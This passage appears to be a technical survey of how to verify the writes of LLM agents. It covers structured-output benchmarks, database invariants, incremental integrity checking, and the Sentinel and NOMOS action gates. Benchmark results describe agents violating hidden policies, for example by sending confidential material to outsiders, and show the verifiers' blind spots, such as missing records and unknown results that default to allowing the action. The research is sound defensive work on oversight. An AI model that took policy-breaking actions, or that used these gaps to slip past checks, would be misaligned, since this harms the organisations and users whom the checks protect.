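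According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation, this feature of its Claude models does not support numerical limits such as `maximum`, limits on text length, or schemas that refer to themselves. A request that uses an unsupported feature gets an error. The documentation does not list conditional rules as either supported or unsupported, so a developer would have to test them.

OpenAI's guide *Structured outputs* allows numerical limits but requires every field to be present, so a developer makes a field optional by letting it be null. In the order schema, `cancel_reason` would then appear in every order, usually as null. A cancelled order with a null reason would pass the conditional rule because the field is still present. The schema for the trial state therefore has to be stricter than the one the developer gives the engine.

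Anthropic supports enumerated values but doesn't guarantee their capitalization, so a response can capitalize a value differently from the schema without producing an error. Both companies also warn that a response may not match the schema if the model refuses or the response reaches its length limit.

Other services don't always report which schema rules they don't enforce. dottxt, a company that sells a competing service, reported in February 2026 that Google's Gemini silently ignores unsupported schema properties. Databricks' *Structured outputs* states that its model services don't enforce size limits such as `maxLength`. Returning an error is safer, since a developer who doesn't get one may believe that the limit is enforced.

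Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, measured this difference across six engines. They collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and checked the generated text with an ordinary validator. On the GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the results were:

| Engine | Schemas accepted | Schemas with valid output |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 61% | 39% |
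| XGrammar | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% |
| No engine | 100% | 13% |

OpenAI's engine rejected most of these schemas but produced valid output for the ones it accepted. XGrammar accepted far more but often produced invalid output. It allowed invalid data in 38 of the 45 feature categories in the official JSON Schema test suite. Timeouts also counted as failures, which explains much of Outlines' low score. The open-source engines ran with a very small model. The results date from January 2025, so they aren't a guide to which engine to choose now.

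An engine can also be too strict. The fields of a JSON object can come in any order, but many engines impose one because, as Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *DConstrain*, an engine that allows any order has to track which required fields the model has already written. With $k$ required fields there are $2^k$ possible combinations, and an engine built as a finite-state machine needs at least that many states. That is 8 states for three fields and more than a million for 20.

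Their system records which fields have been written as it runs, instead of preparing every combination in advance. They built it for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once. Allowing fields in any order raised the accuracy of one such model, DiffusionGemma, from 37.27% to 81.56% on a function-calling test. The effect may be much smaller for models that write from left to right, but the result shows that an engine can lower accuracy by excluding valid output.

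### What the checks cost

An ordinary validator takes little compute compared with a model call. Its work grows with the size of the document, though, so validating a large record in full after every small patch can be wasteful. If each rule involves only one order, the verifier can check just the orders that changed.

Constrained decoding has two costs of its own: turning the schema into a form that the engine can use, and selecting the permitted tokens at each step. Geng and colleagues measured both with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single graphics processor. These are the median times for GitHub schemas with 30 to 100 fields:

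| Engine | Preparing the schema | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| No engine | none | 16.7 ms |
| Guidance | 0.01 s | 7.6 ms |
| Llamacpp | 0.06 s | 29.1 ms |
| Outlines | 8.05 s | 46.6 ms |

Guidance is faster than using no engine because it fills in text without running the model wherever the schema permits only one continuation, such as the name of the next field.

Anthropic keeps a prepared schema for 24 hours after its last use, so the delay mostly affects the first request. A purchasing system that generated a new schema for every step, with the latest vendors and budget, would lose most of this benefit. Preparation can take at most 180 seconds, and the company advises developers to avoid optional fields because each one roughly doubles part of the work.

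Researchers disagree about whether forcing a model to follow a format makes its answers worse. Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that would otherwise write "89,000", but the format forbids commas. It might instead write 890000, which is valid but ten times too large. In their own tests, though, constrained decoding slightly improved accuracy. With Guidance, the share of correct answers on school mathematics problems rose from 80.1% to 83.8%.

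### How often valid output is wrong

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models put the wrong values into valid JSON. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to return an object containing the answer. The main test used 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages. Smaller tests used 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting recordings, which the researchers supplied as text so that the models' ability to process images and audio didn't affect the scores.

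*Value accuracy* is the share of individual values that exactly match the reference answer. A response that fails the schema scores zero. These are the results for five of the 21 models on the Wikipedia passages:

| Model | Fits the schema | Value accuracy | Whole object correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
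| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

The paper reports value accuracy of 69.3% to 83.0% for models whose responses fit the schema more than 97% of the time. The lower figure belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which the paper's own table does not place above 97%. For the 16 models that are above 97%, the range is 75.4% to 83.0%. GPT-OSS-20B had low accuracy largely because so many of its responses scored zero. Dividing its value accuracy by its rate of valid responses gives about 81%, higher than Schematron-8B's 76%.

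For a write to a database, the last column matters more than value accuracy, because an order with the right vendor and the wrong price is still wrong. But exact matching exaggerates the problem. "United States" scores zero if the reference is "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. The paper's sample record includes a free-text explanation, which a model would hardly ever reproduce word for word. GLM-4.7 scores 88.4% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for shared words, so a substantial gap remains.

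Constrained decoding did little to close the gap between valid structure and correct values. Singh and colleagues tested it with three models on the meeting transcripts, where value accuracy was already very low. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid responses from 86.0% to 95.6% and value accuracy from 23.7% to 27.0%. Most of the accuracy gain came from fewer responses scoring zero. Among valid responses, accuracy rose only from about 27.6% to 28.2%. For GPT-5.4, both figures fell slightly.

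Stronger models have been tested since. Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first on the Wikipedia passages in July 2026, with a value accuracy of 84.5%, only 1.5 points above GLM-4.7. Across all three kinds of material combined, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score 79.5% and 78.7%, slightly below GPT-5.4's 79.8%. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they may do better in normal use. The July list also lacks more recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Interfaze, the company behind the benchmark, ranks its own model on the leaderboard, which is a reason for some caution.

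That benchmark mostly tests whether a model can find facts in a text. Yin Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested something closer to order C, which was turning a customer's request into a restaurant order. The test has 300 requests and a menu of seven items. Some requests are simple, while others involve allergies, diets or items that the restaurant doesn't sell. Li ran four open models with the schema in the prompt, then again with the provider also enforcing it. With enforcement, the results were:

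| Model | Fits the schema | Exactly correct | Accepted when it should not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

In two failures, the model's output fit the schema. In one, a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and Qwen ordered two with avocado. In the other, a customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles, and Gemma accepted the order.

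Gemma's score of 2.0% probably understates its performance. It scored zero in eight of the ten categories and 3% on the simplest orders, which suggests that it repeated some small mismatch that exact scoring counted as an error every time. Its result in the last column is harder to explain this way, because it amounts to 125 bad acceptances, all in categories that together hold 150 requests. GPT-OSS 120B, by contrast, almost always decided correctly whether to accept an order, and most of its errors were in the details.

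Enforcing the schema helped Llama most. Its valid output rose from 68.7% to 100%, and its bad acceptances fell from 13.3% to 8.3%. The change in its exactly correct orders was too small to distinguish from chance, as it was for GPT-OSS and Qwen. The requests were synthetic, and all four models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the rates don't predict how a current system would perform.

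Prompting a weak model to produce valid structure can make its values less accurate. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared five ways of prompting 22 models to extract data from 995 messages. The methods that secured valid structure in smaller or less reliable models also increased the number of wrong values. A developer who tracked only the rate of valid output would have counted this as an improvement.

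Li recommends checking each order against the menu and the safety rules after it passes schema validation. If an order fails that check over something like an allergy, the system should ask the customer instead of correcting the order on its own.

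## Checking invariants over the whole state

To catch the suspended vendor and the overspending in order C, the verifier evaluates invariants on the trial state. People usually write these rules.

### State invariants and transition invariants

Let $S$ be the full state before the write and $S'$ the trial state. A *state invariant*, $\text{Inv}(S')$, depends only on the trial state. A *transition invariant*, $\text{Inv}(S, S')$, compares the trial state with the old one.

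Write $O(S)$ for the orders in $S$ and $V(S)$ for the vendors. Every order must refer to a vendor that exists:

$$\forall o \in O(S'):\ \text{vendor}(o) \in V(S')$$

The orders that nobody has cancelled must fit the budget:

$$\sum_{\substack{o \in O(S') \\ \text{status}(o) \neq \text{cancelled}}} \text{amount}(o) \ \leq\ \text{budget}(S')$$

No two orders may share a number:

$$\forall o_1, o_2 \in O(S'):\ \text{number}(o_1) = \text{number}(o_2) \Rightarrow o_1 = o_2$$

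These three are state invariants. The rule on changes of status is a transition invariant. If $L$ is the list of permitted pairs of old and new status, the rule is

$$\forall o \in O(S) \cap O(S'):\ (\text{status}_S(o),\ \text{status}_{S'}(o)) \in L.$$

The list would contain (draft, approved) and every pair in which the status stays the same, but not (approved, draft). The rule covers only orders that exist in both states, so it doesn't stop anyone from creating an order that is already approved. Preventing that requires a second transition invariant that every new order starts as a draft.

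With order C, the total is 10,300, so the verifier rejects the order. At the quoted price of 1,400, the total would be 9,900, which would satisfy the budget rule.

Choosing the wrong kind of invariant can block legitimate work. Suppose a developer writes the vendor rule as a state invariant requiring every order's vendor to be active. Then nobody can suspend V9 while the record contains any order from it, even one delivered years ago. A transition invariant that applies only to new orders allows the suspension and still blocks order C.

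Li's program for robots uses both state and transition invariants. The state invariants require identifiers to be unique and relations to point to existing objects. The transition invariant requires each update to specify the revision it builds on, and the result gets the next revision number. A rule about a longer history, such as a limit of three price changes per order, can become a state invariant if the state stores that history.

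### Leaving the checks to the database or the model

A database can enforce some of these rules without a separate verifier. It handles uniqueness and references well because each check takes only a quick index lookup. The budget rule is harder because most databases restrict a `CHECK` condition to a single row. Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major system, Oracle 26ai, that supports the general assertions included in the SQL standard since 1992, and its support has significant limits. Their examples of rules that most databases can't express directly include a limit of five advisees per instructor and an identifier that must be unique across three tables.

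They also tested whether a model would write the missing checks itself. They chose six rules and described one database write that each rule governed. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each wrote the SQL five times, first without the rules in the prompt and then with all six.

| What the SQL did | Rules absent from the prompt | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 4 |
| Changed nothing if the write would break the rule, with no error | 0 | 40 |
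| Raised an error if the write would break the rule | 0 | 15 |
| Empty response | 0 | 1 |

The 40 silent statements are risky in a different way. If order C were over budget, the database would report success with zero rows changed, and a program that didn't count the rows would proceed as if the order existed. Only one of the 60 responses in the second column used PostgreSQL's general protection against simultaneous writes. Kalumin and Deshpande read the SQL instead of running it and covered only six scenarios, but the variety is a problem in itself, because a rule that each statement implements afresh is enforced only when that statement is correct.

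### Checking only what a write can break

The simplest verifier evaluates every invariant on the entire trial state after every write, as Bai and Cai and Zhang and colleagues describe. This is fine for a small document, but for a large one the verifier mostly repeats checks whose results can't have changed.

Kowalski, Sadri and Soper, in *Integrity Checking in Deductive Databases* (1987), start from the fact that if a database satisfied its constraints before a transaction, any violation afterwards must involve at least one of the changes. The check can therefore begin with the changes and work outward to the rules they affect.

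The first way to save work is to skip rules that don't depend on anything the write changed. Adding order C affects the rules on budget, references and order numbers. It can't affect the rule that every vendor has a tax number, so the verifier doesn't need to check that rule.

The second is to narrow the rules that remain. Martinenghi (2024), in *Simplified integrity checking for an expressive class of denial constraints*, works through a book database in which $b(X, Y)$ means that there is a book with ISBN $X$ and title $Y$. No ISBN may have two titles. In the notation of the field, which states what must never occur, the rule is

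$$\leftarrow b(X, Y) \land b(X, Z) \land Y \neq Z.$$

Now someone adds a book with ISBN $i$ and title $t$. After the write, every book is either an old one or the new one, so a pair of conflicting books could arise in four ways:

- Both books are old. The rule held before the write, so this can't happen.
- The first is old and the second is new.
- The first is new and the second is old, which is the same conflict in the other order.
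- Both are the new book. It would need a title different from its own.

Only the conflict between an old book and the new one needs checking:

$$\leftarrow b(i, Y) \land Y \neq t$$

The verifier looks up ISBN $i$ and confirms that no existing book with that ISBN has a title other than $t$. It doesn't compare any other books. Because $i$ and $t$ are placeholders, a developer can derive the short rule once for each kind of write and reuse it.

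This short rule is a *pre-test*, a condition on the old state that predicts whether the new state will be valid. If $D$ is the old database, $D^U$ the database after update $U$, and $\Gamma$ the set of constraints, then $\Gamma^U$ is a pre-test when, for every $D$ that satisfies $\Gamma$,

$$D^U \text{ satisfies } \Gamma \iff D \text{ satisfies } \Gamma^U.$$

A *post-test* is a similar shortcut that the verifier runs on the new state. Decker and Martinenghi (2024), in *Don't go gaga with GIGO*, point out that a pre-test avoids making the change and undoing it. With a copy-on-write overlay, though, undoing a change takes almost no work. Pre-tests suit typed tool calls such as `create_order`, whose effects a developer knows in advance. A free-form patch can combine changes in ways that nobody anticipated, so applying it and testing the result is usually simpler.

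The budget rule involves a sum, which needs a little arithmetic as well as logic. Let $T$ be the total of the existing orders, $a$ the new amount and $B$ the budget. The total in the trial state is $T + a$, so if the system stores $T$, the whole rule reduces to

$$T + a \leq B.$$

For order C, this again gives 8,500 + 1,800 = 10,300, but the verifier reads one stored number instead of every order. For a patch with several changes, the verifier adds the new amounts and subtracts the removed ones.

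Storing extra data to speed up checks is also an old idea. In *Fast Maintenance of Integrity Assertions Using Redundant Aggregate Data* (1980), Bernstein, Blaustein and Clarke proposed a method that automatically chooses which minimum and maximum values to store. Suppose the department caps each order at 7,000 and someone proposes lowering the cap to 5,000. If the system stores the largest order amount, 6,000, the verifier can refuse the change without reading the orders. But a maximum is harder to maintain than a total. If the department cancels order A, the largest order, the system can update the total with one subtraction, but it has to find the next-largest order to update the maximum.

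Each stored value also adds a little work to every write that affects it. Ross, Srivastava and Sudarshan showed in *Materialized View Maintenance and Integrity Constraint Checking* (1996) that storing additional derived tables can still reduce the total work of keeping the others up to date. Choosing the best set of tables to store is a hard optimization problem.

Kalumin and Deshpande built a modern version of the idea for PostgreSQL. Their *constraint indexes* keep in memory only the identifiers, unique values and counts needed to check the rules. With 256 clients writing at once, they were up to 2.41 times as fast as the better of two conventional methods that also enforced the rules correctly.

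### When the shortcuts fail

A stored total can be wrong. Suppose someone corrects order B from 2,500 to 3,000 using a program that doesn't update the stored total $T$. $T$ stays at 8,500 while the true total is 9,000. An order for 1,400 now passes the check because it brings $T$ to 9,900, but the department has committed 10,400.

Kalumin and Deshpande therefore require the stored data to match what the underlying tables would produce whenever no transaction is in progress. Their prototype relies on every relevant write calling its functions, and it doesn't block direct SQL statements that skip them. It can rebuild the stored data from the tables, which would correct a wrong total but not undo orders that had already passed because of it.

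Skipping rules is only safe if the verifier has a complete list of each rule's inputs. The budget rule reads each order's status as well as its amount, because cancelled orders don't count. Suppose the department lets people reinstate cancelled orders, but the developer listed only amounts and the budget as the rule's inputs. Reinstating an order for 2,000 changes only its status, so the verifier skips the budget rule and the total rises to 10,500.

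Some dependencies pass through facts that the database derives instead of storing. In an example from Kowalski and colleagues, a registered alien has a right of residence unless he has a criminal record, and every employed person must have a right of residence. If someone adds a criminal record for Alan, who is registered and employed, he loses his right of residence and the state becomes invalid, even though the employment rule doesn't mention criminal records and no stored record of residence has changed. Their method needs special inference steps to detect when an update deletes a derived fact in this way.

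A write can also make a rule apply to existing data that it didn't cover before. Kalumin and Deshpande cite a rule that each forum with members must have a moderator who moderates no other forum with members. Adding the first member to an empty forum can break this rule, even though the write doesn't change any moderator assignments.

In agent memory, a single change can affect a long chain of records. *MemTX* (2026), a system for managing such memory, requires that no committed record descend from a revoked one, even through several intermediate records. When someone revokes a record, the verifier must therefore trace everything derived from it. The developers checked this rule mechanically on the working program over a bounded range of cases, which is weaker than a proof for all cases.

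A verifier can reduce the risk of missing dependencies by recording what each rule reads when it runs, instead of relying on a hand-written list of inputs. The record has to include which items belong to each collection the rule reads. Otherwise, the verifier would miss that adding order C affects the budget rule, because the addition changes no location that the rule had previously read.

The old state may also be invalid already. Decker and Martinenghi write that hardly any real database satisfies all its intended rules, and they show how a formally correct shortcut can then go wrong. Their counterexample can be adapted to the purchasing department. Suppose the rule is that no order may go to a suspended vendor, and the proposed write adds an order to V9, which is suspended, so the verifier must refuse it. An absurd test would accept the write if the old state already contains an order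 to a suspended vendor, and refuse it otherwise. When the old state is valid, no such order exists, so the test correctly refuses the write and therefore meets the definition of a pre-test. But if one bad order slipped in last year, the test accepts the new one.

No developer would write that test deliberately, but a program that simplifies rules automatically could produce an equivalent one, since the definition permits it. Decker and Martinenghi call a test *inconsistency-tolerant* if, whenever a write passes the test, every individual case of a rule that held before the write still holds afterward. The ISBN test has this property, so two old books with conflicting titles don't prevent it from catching a new conflict. Several classical methods also have it, provided they don't use one rule to simplify another. With such a method, a verifier can keep new errors out before anyone repairs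 the old ones.

This helps less with the budget, because the rule has only one case for the whole department. The test $T + a \leq B$ works even if the old state is invalid, as long as $T$ is accurate. If commitments already total 10,300, it correctly rejects every new order. But it also rejects a patch that reduces order A by 200, because the new total of 10,100 is still over the budget. The developer has to decide whether to accept changes that make a violation smaller.

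### How Sentinel checks an action

Wu and Gong built a verifier called Sentinel for assistants that handle email and files at work. Sentinel represents the full state as a graph, with contacts, documents, projects and groups as nodes and relationships such as membership as edges. Each node has labels that the assistant doesn't see, such as a document's permitted audience or whether a contact is still active.

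When the assistant tries to send, share, forward or delete something, Sentinel takes five steps:

1. It translates the action into changes to the graph. Sharing a file adds an edge that represents data flowing from the file to the recipient, and deleting an email thread removes a node.
2. It forks the graph with a copy-on-write overlay.
3. It applies the changes to the overlay.
4. It checks seven invariants.
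5. It allows the action, blocks it, or asks the user to confirm.

Reading a file is always allowed, but Sentinel records each read. In one example, a user asks the assistant to read an overview written for partners, read an internal financial report, and email a summary of both to Tom, who works at another company. The email would add two edges, one from each document to Tom. Partners may see the overview, but the report is internal, so Sentinel blocks the email.

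| Invariant | What it requires | If violated |
|---|---|---|
| Active recipient | every recipient is still active | block |
| Context boundary | material from an internal session stays internal | block |
| Information flow | each document's labels permit this recipient | block |
| Content fingerprint | figures from a confidential document follow that document's rules | block |
| Recipient context | no project member shares the recipient's name | ask |
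| Scope boundary | the recipient may receive material from this project | ask |
| Liveness | a deletion doesn't remove anything marked important | ask |

The content fingerprint covers confidential figures that the user typed without opening a file. Sentinel searches the email for specific amounts and percentages that also occur in confidential documents. If it finds one, it adds an artificial node with the document's labels, and the information-flow rule then applies to that node. The search would miss a paraphrase or a rounded number.

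Sentinel would need additions to check order C. It can represent a graph change only as adding an edge, removing a node or adding an artificial node. None of these changes a value, so Sentinel can't represent an order moving from draft to approved.

### Holds, violated or unknown

Each Sentinel invariant has three possible results: holds, violated, or unknown because the graph lacks a fact the rule needs. Wu and Gong specify that an unknown result leads to a question for the user.

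A verifier can sometimes reach a definite result even when data is missing. Suppose it can't read the amount of order B, which the schema requires to be positive. A new order for 1,400 brings the known total to 7,400, so the result is unknown, because the budget rule holds only if order B's amount is at most 2,600. A new order for 4,500 brings the known total to 10,500, which violates the rule because it already exceeds the budget of 10,000 and order B can only add to it.

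When a verifier combines several rules, the result is a violation if any rule is violated, and unknown if none is violated but at least one is unknown. Treating unknown as "holds" is an easy mistake, and it would remove the benefit of having a third value. SQL does this with `CHECK` conditions, where the database accepts a row if a missing value makes the condition unknown.

Sentinel may do the same. Its published algorithm collects only the results marked as violated and allows the action if there are none. An unknown result therefore leads to "allow", contrary to the definition, unless the individual check reports a missing fact as a violation. Wu and Gong's list of open questions also includes asking the user, instead of defaulting to "allow", when relevant records are absent.

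### Does the cost depend only on the size of the change?

Wu and Gong claim that Sentinel's checking time is $O(|M|)$, where $M$ is the set of proposed changes, so it grows in proportion to the number of changes and doesn't depend on the size of the graph. They argue that creating the overlay takes constant time and that each invariant check loops over only the changes or their recipients, looking up labels as it goes.

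This is plausible for their seven rules, given suitable indexes, because each rule concerns the labels of things the action touches. It doesn't hold for every invariant on such a graph. Checking the budget by adding up $n$ existing orders takes $O(n + |M|)$ time, even for a single new order. Storing the total reduces this to $O(|M|)$. For the *MemTX* rule on revoked records, the time depends on how many records descend from the revoked one, and storing a single number doesn't avoid that work.

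Also, $|M|$ is not always small. An email adds an edge from every document the assistant has read in the session, so a one-line message sent after reading 50 documents produces 50 changes.

The measured time was under a millisecond on graphs of about 100 nodes. That is fast enough for practical use at that size, but it doesn't confirm the scaling claim, because adding up 100 order amounts would also take well under a millisecond.

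Another of their theorems states that adding a sound set of invariants never causes the verifier to miss a violation it would otherwise have caught, because each rule can only add reasons to reject an update. But this also means each added rule can increase false rejections, which the theorem doesn't address.

### What PhantomPolicy measured

Wu and Gong tested models and verifiers on PhantomPolicy, their benchmark of 120 tasks in an invented company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. In 60 tasks, carrying out the request would break a policy that the model can't see. The other 60 are similar but safe. Three of the contacts are named John Chen: a lawyer who used to work for the company, a lawyer who works for it now, and a manager on its own staff.

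Five models attempted every task, and people reviewed all 600 traces (records of what the models did). The reviewers changed 32 of the original labels because a model sometimes avoided the expected violation or committed an unexpected one.

| Model | Violations in 60 risky tasks | The same with general rules in the prompt | Violations in 60 safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 18 | 2 |
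| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 51 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 15 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 19 | 3 |

The models were instructed to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably raised the rates in the first column. Adding the company's general rules to the prompt cut violations on the risky tasks from 286 to 122 out of 300, but the models still had no information about which documents and contacts the rules applied to.

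Wu and Gong then ran Sentinel on the original traces, along with a simple content filter that searched the visible text for sums of money, certain percentages and words such as "salary". These are the totals over all five models, with one trace missing for Sentinel:

| | Content filter | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.8% | 93.0% |
| Violations caught, out of 304 | 122 | 267 |
| Violations missed | 182 | 37 |
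| False alarms | 5 | 5 |

Sentinel's whole advantage comes from catching more violations, since it and the filter raised the same number of false alarms. The comparison shows how much the hidden labels help, but not how Sentinel would compare with a commercial product, which Wu and Gong say they didn't design the filter to represent.

The paper doesn't break down Sentinel's misses by category, but 24 of the 37 were in tasks designed to be risky, mostly ones in which the assistant deleted or forwarded something important or combined material from several documents. In ten of these 24, Sentinel asked the user for confirmation. The scoring counted a question as a miss, which puts the rule against deleting important threads at a disadvantage because that rule can only ask. Counting those ten as caught would raise the share of violations caught from 88% to 91%. Whether they should count depends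 on the user, who may not know that the thread matters either.

The other 13 misses were in tasks designed to be safe, where the model did something harmful that the designers hadn't planned. Sentinel caught only five of the 18 unplanned violations, compared with 262 of the 286 violations in the risky tasks. The sample is small, but the difference is large and easy to explain. Wu and Gong wrote the tasks, the invented company and the invariants, and each of their eight categories of violation has a matching invariant. Sentinel's result on unplanned violations is probably a better guide to how it would perform at a company where nobody has categorized the problems beforehand.

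In the main test, the graph contained every fact that the planned violations depended on. A real company's records would have gaps, so Wu and Gong also removed contacts and documents at random and repeated the check 50 times at each level:

| Share of records kept | Average share of violations caught | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | none |
| 90% | 86.8% | 65% to 100% |
| 70% | 68.9% | 45% to 93% |
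| 50% | 51.6% | 28% to 78% |
| 0% | 20% | none |

This experiment starts from 100%, not the 88% of the main test, so the decline is more informative than the levels. Removing one frequently used external contact lowered the share caught by 23 points, while removing any one of eight others made no difference. Sentinel caught only 40% when it had all the records but not the labels that separate internal from external.

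Wu and Gong conclude that missing facts limit such a verifier more than the quality of its invariants does. Their main test only partly supports this, because all 37 misses and all five false alarms occurred with complete records. They attribute these errors to cases that the invariants didn't cover.

Sentinel also judged recorded traces rather than intervening in live sessions. Wu and Gong compared this with simulated live checking on 2,975 tool calls and got the same decision every time. But the recorded model never received a refusal, so the traces can't show whether a blocked assistant would correct its plan or try another route to the same result.

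## Where the invariants come from

A verifier enforces whatever rules it has, including wrong ones. Suppose the developer who wrote the budget rule had forgotten about cancelled orders:

$$\sum_{o \in O(S')} \text{amount}(o) \ \leq\ \text{budget}(S')$$

While orders A and B are both active, this gives the same answers as the correct rule. Then the department cancels order B, which lowers its commitments to 6,000, and someone proposes an order for 3,000. The true total would be 9,000, but the verifier still counts order B, gets 11,500 and rejects the new order.

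There are four main ways to give a verifier its rules. Developers can declare them in the database, experts can derive them from a description of the domain, a language model can translate them from a written policy, or a program can infer them from past data. All four methods can introduce errors.

### Rules declared in the database

Kalumin and Deshpande want rules in the database because it outlasts every program that writes to it and is the last place a system can reliably stop a bad write. Application code was a reasonable place for rules as long as people reviewed it and kept it for years, but nobody reviews the rules in code that a model writes for a single task.

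In the probe described above, the models wrote no checks when the prompt omitted the rules, not even for unique identifiers, which the schema didn't declare but most programmers would assume. With the rules in the prompt, the statements for one identifier rule grew from an average of 16 words to 153, and the models chose incompatible ways of protecting the data. One statement locked seven of the schema's eight tables to add a single row. Another approach enforced the limit of five advisees by locking the instructor's record while counting. That lock only stops writers that also request it, and one response to the same task was a plain update that didn't, so the limit could still be broken.

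A declared rule solves this problem because it applies to every write. But the developer still has to express the rule in terms of tables, and part of it can get lost. For example, the rule might be that no two people share an email address. If the database stores students, instructors and everyone else in separate tables, a uniqueness rule on each table would still let a student and an instructor have the same address.

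### Rules derived from a model of the domain

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* starts from an *ontology*, a structured description of the things in a domain, the processes they go through and the roles involved. A human expert writes the ontology, and a language model then derives the rules:

1. List every policy rule in the ontology. Each one gives at least one invariant.
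2. For every process, list what must be true before it can happen. These preconditions are invariants too.
3. Follow the domain's central object, such as a patient or a purchase order, through its life cycle. At each step, a person checks that the rules block every change the expert considers invalid, and adds a rule where they don't.
4. Sort the invariants into local and cross-cutting ones.

The sorting depends on each invariant's *state footprint*, the parts of the state it refers to. An invariant is *local* if its footprint lies within the part of the state that one worker handles. That worker can enforce it. An invariant is *cross-cutting* if its footprint overlaps the parts that two or more workers handle. A central component with access to the full state has to enforce it. In the purchasing department, the budget rule is cross-cutting if one worker drafts orders and another maintains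 the budget. Some invariants fit both definitions, for example when two workers can write to the same orders, and the central component enforces those as well.

One of the paper's domains is the disclosure of security flaws, where nobody may disclose a flaw before a fix is out unless the flaw is already public or the embargo has expired. Without those exceptions, the rule would block legitimate disclosures, much as the flawed budget rule blocks legitimate orders. In the third step, the expert looks for invalid changes that no rule blocks, so they wouldn't catch this kind of error. They would also have to look for valid changes that a rule blocks.

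The evidence for the method is mostly its author's experience with seven domains. The paper doesn't measure how many rules the procedure misses, and its safety guarantee doesn't cover badly specified invariants, because the system enforces those too. The paper leaves the ontology to a person because earlier studies found that models are worse than people at creating ontologies, though one benchmark found them better at reasoning over existing ones. PatchBoard instead has a model write the schema and rules for each task.

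### Rules compiled from written policy

Many organizations already have their rules in prose. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a written policy into a *gate*, a program that allows or blocks each tool call. It works in four passes:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns the clauses into candidate rules. It does this five times, and only candidates that win a majority vote survive.
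3. A program repairs or rejects rules that cannot work.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and reports every repair and rejection.

Each rule names some tools and a condition. A *forbidden* rule blocks those tools while the condition holds, and a *precondition* blocks them until it holds. If the gate lacks the fact it needs to check the condition, a precondition blocks the call but a forbidden rule lets it through. The compiler therefore generally uses preconditions for conditions such as user confirmation. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the model can't get past a rule by claiming that the user agreed.

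The model chooses the conditions from a fixed vocabulary that a person has programmed, with 34 conditions across three domains. For the purchasing department, someone would have to program a condition such as "this order exceeds the budget". If that person forgot to account for cancelled orders, the compiler's checks wouldn't detect the error, because they don't establish that a condition has the same meaning as the policy.

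The third pass looks for structural defects. In one case, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the user first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. The compiler detects when a rule blocks a tool until that same tool has run, and removes the tool from the rule. It also removes confirmation requirements from tools that only look things up, and it drops a tool from a rule if the rule's condition depends on an argument that the tool doesn't accept.

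Such defects affected 29 of 79 candidates from an airline's policy and 7 of 53 from a retailer's. In a separate test on a fixed set of candidates, Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for the airline and 3 of the 5 for the retailer could not function.

### How well the compiled rules worked

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer-service agent and another plays the customer. The agent was gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model. It attempted 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each.

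They measured success with pass^k, the probability that $k$ attempts at the same task all succeed. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded, the estimate for one task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the score is the average over all tasks. With five attempts, pass^5 is simply the share of tasks that succeeded every time. They also measured how many of the agent's writes broke the policy, using separate rules that people had written by hand.

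| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Airline, pass^3 | 23.0% | 37.0% |
| Airline, pass^5 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Retail, pass^1 | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Retail, pass^4 | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| Airline, writes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail, writes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |

The improvement in airline success is statistically significant for $k$ from 2 to 4, but not for $k = 1$ or $k = 5$. Neither retail difference in success is significant. The airline agent probably improved because a forbidden write usually leaves the database in a state that the benchmark counts as a failure, so blocking the write gives the agent another chance.

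The violation rates depend partly on interpretation. If one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced writes, the airline rate without the gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. With the gate, 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations fell under two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules. A missed clause produces no error, so an operator wouldn't know that the gate wasn't enforcing it.

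The hand-written rules also contained a mistake. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but allows a passenger to change cabin if the flights stay the same. The compiled rule and the hand-written rule both blocked these cabin changes, so comparing the two made the wrong refusals look correct. Yu and colleagues found the mistake when they reviewed individual refusals against the full policy.

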